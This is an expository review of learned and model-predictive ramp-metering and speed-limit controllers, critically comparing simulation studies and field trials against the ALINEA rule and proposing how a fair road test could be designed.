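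The policy set the metering rates of all 29 on-ramps every 32 seconds. Its input was three numbers for each of the 167 cells: the traffic density, whether the cell had an off-ramp, and the number of vehicles queueing on its on-ramp (on a logarithmic scale). The reward was the number of vehicles that had left the freeway in the past 32 seconds.

Belletti and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. For each ramp the network outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the program draws the metering rate from that curve. Training then changes the network's weights in the direction

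average over runs of [ Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] × [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of the action taken at step t. The first bracket is the direction that makes a run's actions more likely, and the second is the run's discounted total reward. Actions from high-scoring runs therefore become more likely than actions from low-scoring ones. A four-hour run contains 450 decisions, each setting 29 rates, and the formula gives all of them the same credit, so the program needs many runs to tell good rates from bad ones.

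The first three layers of the network are convolutional, so they process traffic around every ramp in the same way. The network learns more from each run because these layers use experience from all the ramps. A last layer turns the result into a metering rate. If all ramps share that layer, the policy can't adapt to a ramp where the freeway narrows. With a separate last layer for each ramp, the network has many more weights to learn and, according to Belletti and colleagues, does not reach a good policy.

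Their compromise, mutual weight regularisation, gives ramp j its own weights Wⱼ but subtracts a penalty from the training objective:

(α/2) Σ (Wⱼ − W₀)²

All ramps share the reference weights W₀. The ramps learn separately when α is zero, and they all end up with the same weights when α is very large. For values in between, a ramp's weights can differ from W₀ if this raises the reward by more than the penalty.

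The table gives the results for the congested period.

| Control | Vehicle-hours (lower is better) | Vehicle-miles (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No metering | 11,085 | 639,709 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, shared last layer | 10,617 | 643,605 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, mutual weight regularisation | 10,575 | 644,334 |
| ALINEA | 10,514 | 644,522 |

Compared with no metering, ALINEA cut vehicle-hours by 5.2%. Belletti and colleagues' deep reinforcement learning method cut them by 4.6%, which is 89% of ALINEA's improvement. They report 96%, which is correct for vehicle-miles but not for vehicle-hours.

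The abstract's claim that the approach beat the state of the art in metering refers to a separate experiment on a simulated San Francisco Bay Bridge. There the policy learned to make the flow off the bridge follow a prescribed pattern, using only the time as input. This task differs from reducing congestion, and the experiment did not include ALINEA.

### How fair the comparison was

ALINEA was unusually well set up. Traffic engineers at California PATH, a transport research centre, calibrated it, and it used the exact parameter values built into the simulator. On a real freeway, engineers have to estimate the best occupancy, which changes with the weather and the mix of vehicles. ALINEA may also have been hard to improve on. *Sufficient Optimality Conditions for Distributed, Non-Predictive Ramp Metering* (2016) notes that in one version of this kind of traffic model, any steady state that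 ALINEA reaches has the highest possible flow. ALINEA rarely settles exactly into a steady state because traffic keeps changing, but a competitor could improve only on those deviations.

The learned policy had advantages too. It received the density every 200 metres and the queue at every ramp, whereas a basic ALINEA meter needs only the occupancy near its own ramp. The policy also trained in a simulator that experts had already calibrated, although Belletti and colleagues present the lack of calibration as their method's great strength. An agency copying the method would need such a simulator.

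The paper does not state whether the vehicle-hours include time spent in ramp queues. If they don't, any controller could improve its score by keeping drivers waiting on the ramps. Vehicle-miles rose under all three metering methods, so they did not save time merely by keeping cars off the freeway. Still, the reward counts a ramp queue only indirectly, because a car on the ramp has not yet left the freeway, and the paper describes no limit on queue length.

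The Interstate 210 experiment also does not show how the policy would handle unfamiliar conditions. Belletti and colleagues describe no variation in demand or driver behaviour between training and testing, and they give one score per controller with no measure of spread. During training, the program varied the metering rates at random, which they say helps to prevent overfitting. They did simulate accidents and random arrivals on the Bay Bridge, where the policy controlled only one entry.

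The gains were small partly because the simulated freeway had little congestion to remove. Even without metering, traffic averaged 58 miles per hour (vehicle-miles divided by vehicle-hours). The simplest version of this type of simulator also has no capacity drop, so a queue leaves a bottleneck at the full rate, and Belletti and colleagues do not mention adding one. Without a capacity drop, metering helps mainly by stopping queues from blocking off-ramps. That could explain why ALINEA saved only 5% here but 20% to 35% in the Toronto simulations.

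### The 2021 judgement and newer tests

Join, Abouaïssa and Fliess (2021), in *Ramp metering*, wrote that deep reinforcement learning methods "do not seem today to perform better than ALINEA". They cite only the paper by Belletti and colleagues as evidence, and it does support the claim. But they make the remark in passing, in a paper that promotes a rival method, and it does not apply to the Toronto results because those controllers were not deep networks.

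The researchers' own experiment is more informative about ALINEA than about reinforcement learning. They simulated three on-ramps on a French motorway and ran ALINEA with two kinds of target. With the target at the critical density, the textbook choice, the results were close to those with no metering. With a target that rose slowly while traffic was fast and fell when it slowed down, ALINEA did almost as well as the researchers' own controller. The choice of target can therefore make ALINEA look nearly useless or nearly as good as its competitor.

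This is a problem for the most favourable recent result. In *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mehamlia, Farhi and Bouali (2026) trained several versions of a deep Q-network at one simulated merge in SUMO. The policy sets a green time of 5 to 40 seconds. The table gives averages over 50 one-hour scenarios with varied demand. Spillback is how long the ramp queue extends beyond the ramp.

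| Control | Total travel time (vehicle-hours) | Change from ALINEA | Spillback (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metering | 160 | +37% | 1 |
| ALINEA | 117 | – | 456 |
| Learned, averages across lanes | 106 | −9% | 94 |
| Learned, with data for the lane nearest the ramp | 105 | −11% | 44 |
| Learned, with positions of some vehicles | 104 | −11% | 69 |

Most of the improvement needed only the sort of data that road detectors supply. The learned controllers also had less spillback than ALINEA, so they did not save travel time by filling the ramp. But their reward includes a heavy penalty when the queue passes 90% of the ramp's capacity, while ALINEA evidently had no effective queue limit. The ramp is 204 metres long, enough for about 27 cars, and its demand is at least 1,400 vehicles an hour. If ALINEA cut the metering rate to 550 vehicles an hour, the ramp would fill in about two minutes.

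Mehamlia and colleagues do not report ALINEA's target or gain, so readers cannot tell how much of the 11% comes from learning. Testing ALINEA with a range of targets and a queue override on some of the training scenarios would have taken much less computing than the 2.1 million training steps. They also trained each version only once and acknowledge that their results may not be reproducible with different random seeds.

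Onur and colleagues made a much fairer comparison. Their simulated freeway has two metered ramps and carries cars and lorries. They tuned PI-ALINEA automatically, giving it as much computing time as the learned controllers had, on average, for training, and repeated both the tuning and the training five times. Their main score, total time spent, includes time spent in queues. In every case the same model predictive controller divided traffic between two routes, so only the ramp meters differed.

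When that route controller had an accurate traffic model, PI-ALINEA and two kinds of learned meter each reduced total time spent by about 5% compared with no control. The learned meter trained with DDPG, an actor-critic method, exceeded the queue limits much less than PI-ALINEA, and it kept this advantage when the route controller's model was inaccurate. However, one of the five DDPG training runs produced a much worse controller in the hardest scenario, a risk that a study with a single training run cannot reveal.

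In this test, the learned controller handled queues better than a well-tuned rule but saved no more time. The test used only one small simulated network, but its result agrees with the one from Interstate 210. The larger gains come from studies that compared learning with weaker or less well-documented versions of ALINEA. Some researchers now combine learning with ALINEA. In *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control* (2023), the neural network learns partly from ALINEA's decisions.

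Plain ALINEA is not the strongest conventional baseline either. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026) compares it in simulation with two rules that coordinate several ramps without learning. Total travel time was 5,328 hours under ALINEA and 5,077 under METALINE, in which each meter also responds to occupancy at the other ramps. With the best version of the new rule, C-EQ-ALINEA, it was 4,358 hours, 18% less than under ALINEA. But about 9% fewer vehicles set off during that simulation, presumably because full ramps left them no room to enter. Travel time per vehicle was only about 10% lower, and that figure may leave out the time drivers spent waiting to get onto the ramp.

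## Ramp metering that combines learning with a traffic model

ALINEA responds only to traffic near its own ramp. The neural network on Interstate 210 received data from the whole freeway, but had to learn how traffic behaves from rewards alone. Other researchers give their controllers some knowledge of traffic at the start: a set of traffic equations, ALINEA's own decisions, or data from a freeway where ALINEA already controls the ramp meters. This can shorten training, and a controller that plans with equations can also take a ramp-queue limit into account. But a simulated road that follows the same equations is an easy test for such a controller.

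### Planning four minutes ahead

Model predictive control uses a traffic model to compare plans before acting on one. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for Highway Ramp Metering*, describe a version for a single on-ramp. Their model, METANET, divides the freeway into segments and tracks the density and average speed of each one. The density changes as vehicles enter and leave:

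ρ(k + 1) = ρ(k) + (T / Lλ) [q_in(k) − q_out(k) + r(k)]

Here ρ is the density in vehicles per kilometre per lane, T the length of a time step, L the segment's length and λ its number of lanes. Vehicles arrive from upstream at the rate q_in and from the ramp at the rate r, and leave at the rate q_out. If 3,600 vehicles an hour arrive from upstream and 700 from the ramp, and 4,000 leave, the density on a two-lane segment one kilometre long rises by about 0.4 every ten seconds.

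Drivers adjust their speed towards a value that depends on the density:

V(ρ) = v exp[ −(1/a) (ρ/ρ_c)^a ]

where v is the free-flow speed, ρ_c the critical density and a a number that sets the curve's shape. With v = 102 kilometres per hour, ρ_c = 33.5 and a = 1.867, traffic at the critical density settles at about 60 kilometres per hour, and two lanes carry 4,000 vehicles an hour. At a density of 50, the speed falls to 33 and the flow to about 3,300. Further terms slow the traffic when the road ahead is denser or when vehicles merge.

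Once a minute, the controller uses the current densities, speeds and ramp queue to search for the best ramp flows for the next few minutes. It simulates four minutes of traffic under each plan and computes a score that includes the time vehicles spend on the freeway and in the queue, plus a penalty for abrupt changes in the ramp flow. The controller carries out the first minute of the plan with the lowest score, then makes a new plan.

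The ramp queue should not exceed 50 vehicles. This limit is soft, so the controller may exceed it, but every vehicle over 50 adds a penalty. A strict limit could leave the optimisation problem without a solution, for example when the queue is already too long to clear in time. Because the model predicts the queue, the controller can release vehicles before the ramp fills up. However, it needs much more information than ALINEA. Airaldi and colleagues assume that it has measurements of the state of every segment and information about the coming demand.

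### Using the plan as a value function

A wrong traffic model produces bad plans. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) describes a newer combination of planning and learning. It notes that real traffic rarely follows a model's equations exactly, and that learned policies easily overfit the environment they trained in.

The usual remedy for a wrong model is to calibrate it until it predicts well. Airaldi and colleagues instead use Q-learning to adjust the planning problem until it controls traffic well. Here the optimisation problem estimates the value of each action, in place of a neural network. V(s) is the lowest predicted cost from state s, and Q(s, u) is the lowest predicted cost if the first ramp flow has to be u. After each minute, the program calculates

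δ = c + γ V(s′) − Q(s, u)

where c is the cost of that minute, s′ the new state and γ = 0.98. Suppose the plan had a predicted cost of 400, the minute cost 30, and the best plan from the new state has a predicted cost of 390. Then δ = 30 + 0.98 × 390 − 400 = 12.2, so the first plan was too optimistic. The program works out how a small change in each parameter would alter Q, and updates them all:

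θ ← θ + α H⁻¹ Σ δ ∇Q(s, u)

θ stands for the parameters and α for the step size, and the sum runs over a batch of stored steps. The matrix H describes how the error curves, which usually lets the program learn from fewer steps than it would by following the slope alone. It updates the parameters once per four-hour episode and limits each change to 30%.

The controller has 53 learnable parameters. Two of them, the critical density and the parameter *a*, belong to the traffic model. The other 51 are weights in the objective function. Some of these weights apply to the last predicted state and can account for what happens after the four-minute prediction ends.

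### A deliberately wrong start

Airaldi and colleagues tested the method on three kilometres of simulated two-lane freeway with one metered ramp. Each episode has two randomly varied peaks in demand, and congestion also spreads back from the end of the road. In the controller's model, they set the free-flow speed and the parameter a 30% too high and the critical density 30% too low. They also left the cost weights untuned. The model errors partly cancel in the freeway's capacity, which comes to about 4,120 vehicles an hour from the formula for V, only 3% too high. However, the model reaches that capacity at much too low a density.

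Averaged over 15 runs, total time spent fell from about 1,100 vehicle-hours per episode to 700 within about 20 episodes, and the controller learned to respect the queue limit within the first five. If an episode, with its two peaks, represents one working day, 20 episodes correspond to about four weeks on a real road, and drivers would have to put up with the controller's poor performance in the early days.

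The 35% cut is relative to the controller's own bad start. The three rival controllers worked with the same wrong traffic parameters:

- Model predictive control without learning stayed at the initial performance, with long queues and high time spent.
- PI-ALINEA, with a queue override and automatically tuned gains, mostly kept to the queue limit, but time spent was higher and the metering rate changed more abruptly.
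- A neural network trained with DDPG cut time spent about as quickly, but took much longer to learn the queue limit. It had 293,380 parameters to learn.

The comparison omits model predictive control with a well-calibrated model, which an agency would probably try first. PI-ALINEA may also have been given the wrong target. If it used the mistaken critical density, its target corresponded to a flow of about 3,630 vehicles an hour on a freeway that could carry 4,000. Correcting the target could have removed much of its disadvantage. When Onur and colleagues tuned PI-ALINEA carefully in a different test, it saved at least as much time as learned meters.

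The learned parameters are easier to inspect than a neural network, but they are not estimates of real traffic conditions. The critical density moved further from its true value during learning, which made the controller more cautious about congestion. In additional tests with less varied demand, the controller also performed well when it learned only the weights in its objective function and kept the inaccurate traffic model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from better weights rather than a more accurate traffic model.

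The simulated road also followed the METANET equations, so the controller's model differed from it only in its parameter values. Real drivers change lanes, leave uneven gaps and react to lorries in ways that no parameter values can reproduce. Airaldi and colleagues leave tests in a microscopic simulator to future work. They expect performance to drop in unfamiliar conditions, such as a day with a different number of peaks.

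### What planning costs in computing time

During training, Airaldi and colleagues' controller solves the optimisation problem twice per decision, once for V and once for Q. After training, it solves the problem only once per decision. Sun, Jamshidnejad and De Schutter (2024), in *A Novel Framework Combining MPC and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long such planning takes and tried to shorten it. Their controller makes a plan only every five minutes, and a neural network corrects it every minute. The correction can change the metering rate by at most 40% of its full range, which limits the harm an untrained network can do.

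The test used six kilometres of simulated freeway with one metered ramp and two sections with variable speed limits. The table averages the published results over six scenarios with different demand and noise. "Queue excess" is the largest amount by which a queue exceeded its limit, as a share of that limit.

| Control | Time spent (vehicle-hours) | Queue excess | Computing time per five minutes |
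|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,406 | 61% | – |
| Neural network alone | 1,384 | 23% | not given |
| Planning every five minutes | 1,360 | 24% | 0.8 s |
| The same with neural corrections | 1,321 | 6% | 0.7 s |
| Planning every minute | 1,303 | 11% | 22 s |
| Simplified planning every minute | 1,300 | 154% | 2.6 s |

The neural corrections cut time spent by about 3% compared with planning every five minutes. They gave most of the benefit of planning every minute with a thirtieth of the computing time. Simplified planning had the lowest time spent, but only by letting queues grow to about two and a half times their limit.

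On a road this small, the saving in computing time hardly matters. Planning was needed once a minute, and each plan took about four and a half seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The saving would matter more on a freeway like Interstate 210, with 29 meters to plan together. The hybrid trained for 7,500 simulated hours (3,000 episodes of two and a half hours), compared with 320 for Airaldi and colleagues' controller on their smaller road. After as much training as the hybrid, the neural network alone was still worse than no control in three of the six scenarios.

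Sun and colleagues gave their planner wrong values for nearly all its traffic parameters and added random noise to the demand, so their test was somewhat harder than Airaldi and colleagues'. But both studies used the METANET equations for the simulated road as well as for the planner.

### Learning from ALINEA first

A controller can also start from the decisions of an existing rule, without using a traffic model to plan. Hu and Ma do this in *Demonstration-guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Ramp Metering and Perimeter Control*. Perimeter control limits how many vehicles enter a congested part of a city. Their controller starts from the decisions of two rules, ALINEA for the ramps and a feedback rule called Gating for the city areas.

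Each ramp and each city area has its own deep Q-network with a memory of past observations. Every 30 seconds it raises the permitted inflow by 5% of capacity, lowers it by 5% or leaves it alone. Training minimises

(error in the Q-values) + w × (disagreement with the teacher)

The weight w starts at 200, so at first the network mainly copies its teacher. The weight falls to 100 by epoch 25 and to zero by epoch 50. After that, the network learns only from its reward, which depends on the number of trips completed.

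Hu and Ma tested the method on an invented network with four ramps and four city areas, and on a model of Kowloon in Hong Kong with 11 metered ramps, 18 controlled areas and about 228,000 trips in a morning peak. The table shows average travel time in seconds, with the learned results averaged over five training runs.

| Control | Small network | Kowloon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,784 | 2,059 |
| ALINEA and Gating | 2,973 | 1,896 |
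| Imitation learning only | 2,978 | 1,904 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 2,936 | 1,898 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 2,599 | 1,875 |

On the small network, copying alone and exploring alone each improved little on the teachers, but combining them cut travel time by 12.6%. Removing only the demonstrations from the full method raised travel time to 2,892 seconds, so the demonstrations accounted for most of the method's advantage.

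In Kowloon, the method shortened journeys by only 1.1% compared with its teachers, ALINEA and Gating, or 21 seconds on a journey of more than half an hour. Hu and Ma report much larger gains, 46.1% on the small network and 12.9% in Kowloon, because they compare rewards, which roughly measure the time saved relative to no control. The Kowloon figure therefore means that the method saved about 13% more time than the teachers did.

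The teachers could also have been better. Hu and Ma tuned ALINEA and Gating separately, and on the small network ALINEA alone gave a slightly shorter travel time (2,959 seconds) than both rules together. Tuning the two jointly might have reduced the learned controller's lead.

Demonstrations reduce the need for blind exploration, but training still took about 8 hours for the small network and five days for Kowloon. In the journal version, Hu and Ma add parallel training to speed this up. Their controllers do not plan with equations, so errors in a planning model cannot affect them, but they were trained and scored in the same simulator. That simulator treats all vehicles in a city area as moving at one speed, which depends on how many vehicles are there. The controllers have no explicit limit on ramp queues, and waiting vehicles count against them only as uncompleted trips.

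Hu and Ma also tested the trained controllers on the small network at 60% to 150% of normal demand. The benefit almost disappeared at 60%, when there was little congestion to prevent, and was largest from about 110% upwards. They compared these runs only with no control, so it is unclear whether the controllers still outperformed ALINEA.

### Learning the traffic model from data

For a large freeway network, writing down and calibrating a good traffic model is difficult. *Coordinated Ramp Metering Control based on Scalable Nonlinear Traffic Dynamics Model Discovery* presents a controller that avoids this step. It does not use reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

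1. ALINEA runs all the ramp meters while detectors record occupancy and the program records the metering rates.
2. The program fits an equation for how fast occupancy changes at each detector. The candidate terms are a constant, every occupancy and metering rate, and every product of two of them. The fitting method, called sparse regression, sets small coefficients to zero and keeps only the terms that matter most.
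3. Model predictive control uses the fitted equations to choose metering rates for all the ramps together, keeping occupancy as close as possible to 15%.

A product term can capture an effect that depends on conditions, such as a ramp causing more congestion when the freeway upstream is already dense. ALINEA cannot use such links between ramps.

The test network is a SUMO model of three highways around Glendale, near Los Angeles, with eight on-ramps. SUMO is a microscopic simulator, so the simulated traffic did not follow the controller's equations, which made the test harder in this respect than Airaldi and colleagues' or Sun and colleagues'. The test was otherwise easy, because it covered one hour of constant high demand and the controller's model apparently came from data gathered under the same demand. The published check of that model also seems to use the same data used to fit it, so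 the check does not show how well the equations would predict traffic during an accident or a quieter hour.

Average occupancy was 7.5 percentage points away from the target with the new controller, 8.3 with ALINEA and 20.6 with no control. Compared with no control, flow at the detectors rose by an average of 1,999 vehicles an hour with the new controller and 1,794 with ALINEA. The paper's reported 11.43% improvement over ALINEA is relative to ALINEA's increase in flow, not its total flow. If the detectors had averaged 5,000 vehicles an hour under ALINEA, the extra 205 would be an improvement of about 4%. The researchers also chose the planning horizon that gave the new controller the highest flow in this scenario, while ALINEA had a standard gain setting and the same 15% target everywhere. Their data suggest that 15% was wrong at two of the detectors.

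The paper reports no travel times, and the controller has no limit on ramp queues. The controller's meters were green 39% of the time on average, against 34% under ALINEA, so it did not raise freeway flow by holding more vehicles on the ramps. At two seconds of green per vehicle, a meter that is green 39% of the time lets through about 700 vehicles an hour. Demand was apparently 2,000 an hour on each ramp, so about 1,300 vehicles would be waiting at a typical ramp by the end of the hour. Model predictive control could include a queue limit, as Airaldi and colleagues' version does, but the controller would then have to let more vehicles onto the freeway and would probably lose some of its gain in flow.

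## Learned freeway control with incomplete data and on real roads

The planning controllers above need the density and speed of every stretch of freeway, but a working ramp meter has much less data. Its loop detectors measure flow, speed and occupancy at only a few points, so they miss a gap or a slow lorry between two detectors. Connected vehicles supply some of the missing data, but they transmit only their own position and speed. Cameras can cover a whole merge, at least in good weather.

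### Adding connected vehicles to detectors

The deep Q-network of Mehamlia and colleagues cut travel time by 11% compared with a version of ALINEA that had no effective queue limit. It takes two kinds of input. The first is 14 numbers of the kind detectors supply: flow, occupancy and speed upstream and at the merge, the same measurements for the lane nearest the ramp, the ramp queue, and the last green time. The second is a grid of 27 by 5 cells laid over the merge. One layer holds the speeds of connected vehicles, and another marks the cells that contain one, so that a stopped vehicle can be distinguished from an empty cell.

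Convolutional layers process the grid, an ordinary layer processes the 14 numbers, and further layers combine the results. The network then splits into one branch that estimates how good the traffic situation is and another that estimates how much better or worse each of the eight green times would be. This "dueling" design lets the network learn that a jam is bad without learning it separately for every green time.

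Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it uses the highest of several uncertain estimates. If all eight green times are really worth 10 but each estimate is off by up to 2, the highest will usually be well above 10. Training also corrects this bias with double Q-learning, in which one network picks the best action and a second network, with partly different errors, estimates its value.

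Mehamlia and colleagues drew the share of connected vehicles at random between 1% and 99% for each simulated hour of training. The test scenarios apparently varied just as widely, so the results are averages over shares with a mean of around one half. They do not show how the controller would perform with only 5% of vehicles connected.

The grid cut total travel time by 0.85%, or roughly half a second per vehicle, compared with the same learning method using only detectors, including those for the lane nearest the ramp. However, the ramp queue spilled back for longer. With every vehicle connected, the same policy did 2.4% better than the detector version. Adding the lane-level detector data had already saved 1.6%, so an agency might gain more from reading its detectors lane by lane than from waiting for connected cars. Each network was trained only once, and all these differences are small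 enough that luck in training could matter. The simulation also left out communication delays and measurement errors.

### Learning from pictures of traffic

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Ramp Metering*, gave a deep Q-network the position of every vehicle, as traffic cameras might. Each input picture was 4 by 512 pixels and marked the vehicles and the colour of the ramp signal. The network received three successive pictures, which together showed movement, and chose red or green every four seconds. The reward rose with speed at the merge and fell with the length of the ramp queue. During training the network also had to predict that speed and queue length, which pushed it to extract useful information from the pictures.

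The test used a SUMO model of a freeway between Qingdao and Huangdao in China. Over 20 simulated morning peaks, average travel time was 199 seconds with no metering, 180 with a tuned PI-ALINEA and 173 with the learned controller. The learned controller cut average travel time by 13% compared with no metering, but only by about 4% compared with PI-ALINEA. More than 60% of the gap between the two controllers comes from four runs in which PI-ALINEA did worse than no metering. They were close in the other 16 runs, so the learned controller's main advantage in this test was that it avoided such poor results. It also kept ramp queues shorter.

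Liu and colleagues did not train the same network on detector data, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the pictures and how much from learning. Mehamlia and colleagues found only a small gain from complete vehicle positions, which suggests that the pictures may not have contributed much, though the two sites differ.

The program drew the pictures from SUMO's exact vehicle positions, without using a real camera. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weather and the size and colour of vehicles would disturb real video. At Lemgo, rain at night hid a vehicle from the cameras.

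### The missing road trial

A brief search up to December 2026 found no road trial of a learned ramp meter, though one may exist, particularly if an agency ran it without publishing the results. In 2020, *A Novel Ramp Metering Approach Based on Machine Learning and Historical Data* noted that the earlier learned models it reviewed had all been trained and tested in simulation, and that none had been used in a real meter.

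That paper's own method, which uses regression and clustering, did not control a real meter either. The researchers ran it on recorded traffic from Interstate 205 in Oregon and compared its signals with ALINEA's. The comparison shows when each method would have held cars back, but not whether the freeway would have flowed better, because recorded traffic cannot respond to a different signal.

### Interstate 24: speed limits, not ramp meters

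The closest field case is a learned controller that sets speed limits rather than metering ramps. It began controlling the variable speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, on 8 March 2024, and updates the signs on 67 overhead gantries every 30 seconds. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes moving the policy directly from a simulator to the freeway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the controller more fully.

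They trained the policy with a multi-agent version of PPO on a simulated seven-mile stretch of freeway with eight gantries and one congested merge. Every gantry uses the same policy, so it could later run on 67 gantries. The inputs are the speed and occupancy measured by radar at the gantry and at the next one upstream, plus the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The policy picks a speed limit from 30 to 70 miles per hour in steps of ten. The reward discourages high limits in congestion. It encourages gradual steps down before a queue and high limits on a clear road. In training, only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs.

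The team then tested the policy on a simulated version of the full westbound route, and ran it on live sensor data without letting it change the signs. Four safeguards constrain it on the road:

- Action masking prevents a drop of more than 10 miles per hour between gantries. If the next gantry shows 50, the policy can choose 60 at most.
- A speed-matching rule adjusts some choices of 30 or 70 to bring them closer to the actual speed of traffic.
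- A cap enforces the maximum for each stretch, which is 55 or 65 in places.
- A smoothing rule removes a single high limit between two lower ones, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

The table shows how often the policy's choice stood during the first six months, which covered about 34 million decisions.

| Gantries and hours | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
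| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The paper's main figure of 98% leaves out gantries with a maximum below 70, where the cap harmlessly overrides the policy whenever it picks 70 on an open road. The peak-hour figures are more informative, because choosing 70 in light traffic is easy. In the eastbound peak, the safeguards changed more than one decision in eight. None of these figures includes the choices that masking ruled out.

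### What the Nashville team measured

Zhang and colleagues mainly evaluated whether the signs warned drivers of slow traffic ahead. If traffic slows to below 30 miles per hour before the next gantry, the sign should already show 30 when a driver passes it. They checked this for simulated drivers moving through speeds recorded by I-24 MOTION, a set of 276 cameras along about four miles of the freeway. Over 15 weekday mornings, the learned policy gave the correct warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older rule-based system, with about the same rate of false warnings. The older system ran on the same data without controlling the signs, so the comparison is fair for warnings but can't show which system would have produced better traffic.

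The choice of sensor affected both the warnings and their apparent accuracy. The policy receives radar speeds averaged across all lanes and over 90 seconds. When the team also scored it with radar data, it appeared to be right 98% of the time, but its true accuracy, measured with cameras, was 88.6%. When they fed it camera data, still averaged across lanes, its true accuracy rose to 94%. In this case better data did improve a learned controller, and the gain was over a third as large as the gain from replacing the old rule.

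The learned policy also responded to unexpected congestion in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older system. The paper gives no measured change in travel time or delay.

Its evidence on crashes is much weaker than the 26% reduction in the abstract suggests. The team compared the year before variable speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after. The older rule controlled the signs for more than eight months of the second year and the learned policy for less than four, so the comparison cannot isolate the learned policy's effect on crashes.

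| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits lowered, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Speed limits at their maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

The total number of crashes barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Crashes fell by 14% when limits were lowered and rose by 12% when they were not, and the 26% appears to be the sum of the two. For the first year, the researchers had to reconstruct when the signs would have been active. If that reconstruction classed about three more crashes a month as "active" than the live system would have, nearly the same pattern would appear even if the signs had no effect on safety. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it also comes from a before-and-after comparison.

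The deployment shows that a policy trained in simulation can run on a busy freeway for months with suitable safeguards. Ramp metering would be harder in one respect, because drivers can ignore a bad speed limit, while a poorly timed red light holds everyone on the ramp and can block the street behind it.

### Minnesota turns off its meters

The best-known field test of ramp metering did not involve machine learning. By 2000, Minnesota's transport department ran about 430 meters on freeways around Minneapolis and St Paul, and some drivers doubted that they helped. The department commissioned university studies, including simulations, to avoid a shutdown, according to Streets.mn's *Ramp Meter at I-35W* (2014). The state legislature insisted on turning the meters off anyway.

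Cambridge Systematics, the consulting firm that led the evaluation, describes it in *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001). The team collected data with the meters on from 11 September to 15 October 2000. The meters went off on 16 October, and the team kept collecting data until 17 November, but it left out the first week of traffic data after the shutdown to give drivers time to adjust. The study cost $651,600.

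The team chose four freeway corridors to represent different types of routes in the region. Seven instrumented cars measured travel times on the freeways and parallel roads, loop detectors counted vehicles, and observers at the ramps timed the queues. The team also used crash records and surveyed drivers. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Change with meters off |
|---|---|
| Freeway traffic volume | −9% |
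| Peak freeway throughput, in vehicle-miles | −14% |
| Freeway travel time | +22%, or 2.5 minutes over about nine miles |
| Average wait at a metered ramp | −2.3 minutes |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | +91% |
| Peak-period crashes on metered freeways and ramps | +26%, after seasonal correction |

Cambridge Systematics estimated that the meters saved about 25,000 hours of travel time a year across the region, after counting waits on the ramps. A study that measured only the freeway would have found a much larger saving. The time saved was worth $247,000 out of a total annual benefit of $40 million. Nearly all the benefit came from more predictable journeys and fewer crashes, which simulation studies of learned meters seldom measure. The meters also increased estimated fuel use by 5.5 million gallons a year.

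The averages don't show how metering affects different drivers. In *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters*, Levinson and Zhang (2004) found that metering on Trunk Highway 169 helped drivers who travelled more than three exits and hurt those who travelled less. They also concluded that metering might not shorten whole trips once ramp delay was included.

### Weather, darkness and changed habits

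Minnesota had one period with meters followed by one without, so anything else that changed during the autumn could affect the comparison. For traffic data, the team grouped days by weather, daylight and incidents, and compared similar days where those conditions made a difference. Crash counts needed a larger correction. They rose 82%, from 261 to 476, but judging by records from earlier years, shorter days and worse weather would have raised them to 377 anyway. The 26% is the excess over 377. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but an unusually bad November could account for part of it.

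Zhang and Levinson, in *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, also found that meters encouraged drivers to postpone short non-work trips until the meters were off, so the mix of trips differed somewhat between the two periods. A test has to last long enough for drivers' habits to settle. Levinson and Sheikh, in *Traffic Equilibration*, used the shutdown to study how long that takes.

A more recent test in California controlled better for seasonal change. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of an Adaptive Ramp Metering System on I-880* (2026) describes a conventional adaptive system with 136 on-ramps along 45 miles of freeway. In spring 2023 the system ran for four weeks, was off for two, then ran for another four. Metering cut travel time by 4% and average delay by 16%. Congestion was 26% lower in the first four weeks of metering than in the weeks without it, but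 only 9% lower in the last four. If the test had ended after the first two periods, as Minnesota's did, it would have found only the 26% reduction.

### A comparable test of a learned meter

A learned meter should be compared with a well-tuned ALINEA or PI-ALINEA that has a queue override and access to the same sensors, not just with "meters off". A switchback test could assign the two controllers to weekdays at random, switching overnight when the ramps are empty. Daily switching would not give drivers time to change their habits, so a second stage would have to run each controller for several weeks.

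Before that, the learned meter could run on live data without controlling the signal, as on Interstate 24. Engineers could check whether its proposed metering rates would cause long red lights or change suddenly, then add limits on the rate and an automatic return to ALINEA if a sensor failed. The final comparison should include every day assigned to the learned meter, even those when the safeguards took over, because excluding them would leave difficult days out of its score.

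The main measure should be total trip time, from joining the ramp queue to leaving the freeway, reported separately for short and long trips. Researchers should also measure spillback, traffic on nearby streets and how much travel times vary. These measurements need sensors other than those that feed the controller, as Nashville's radar scores show.

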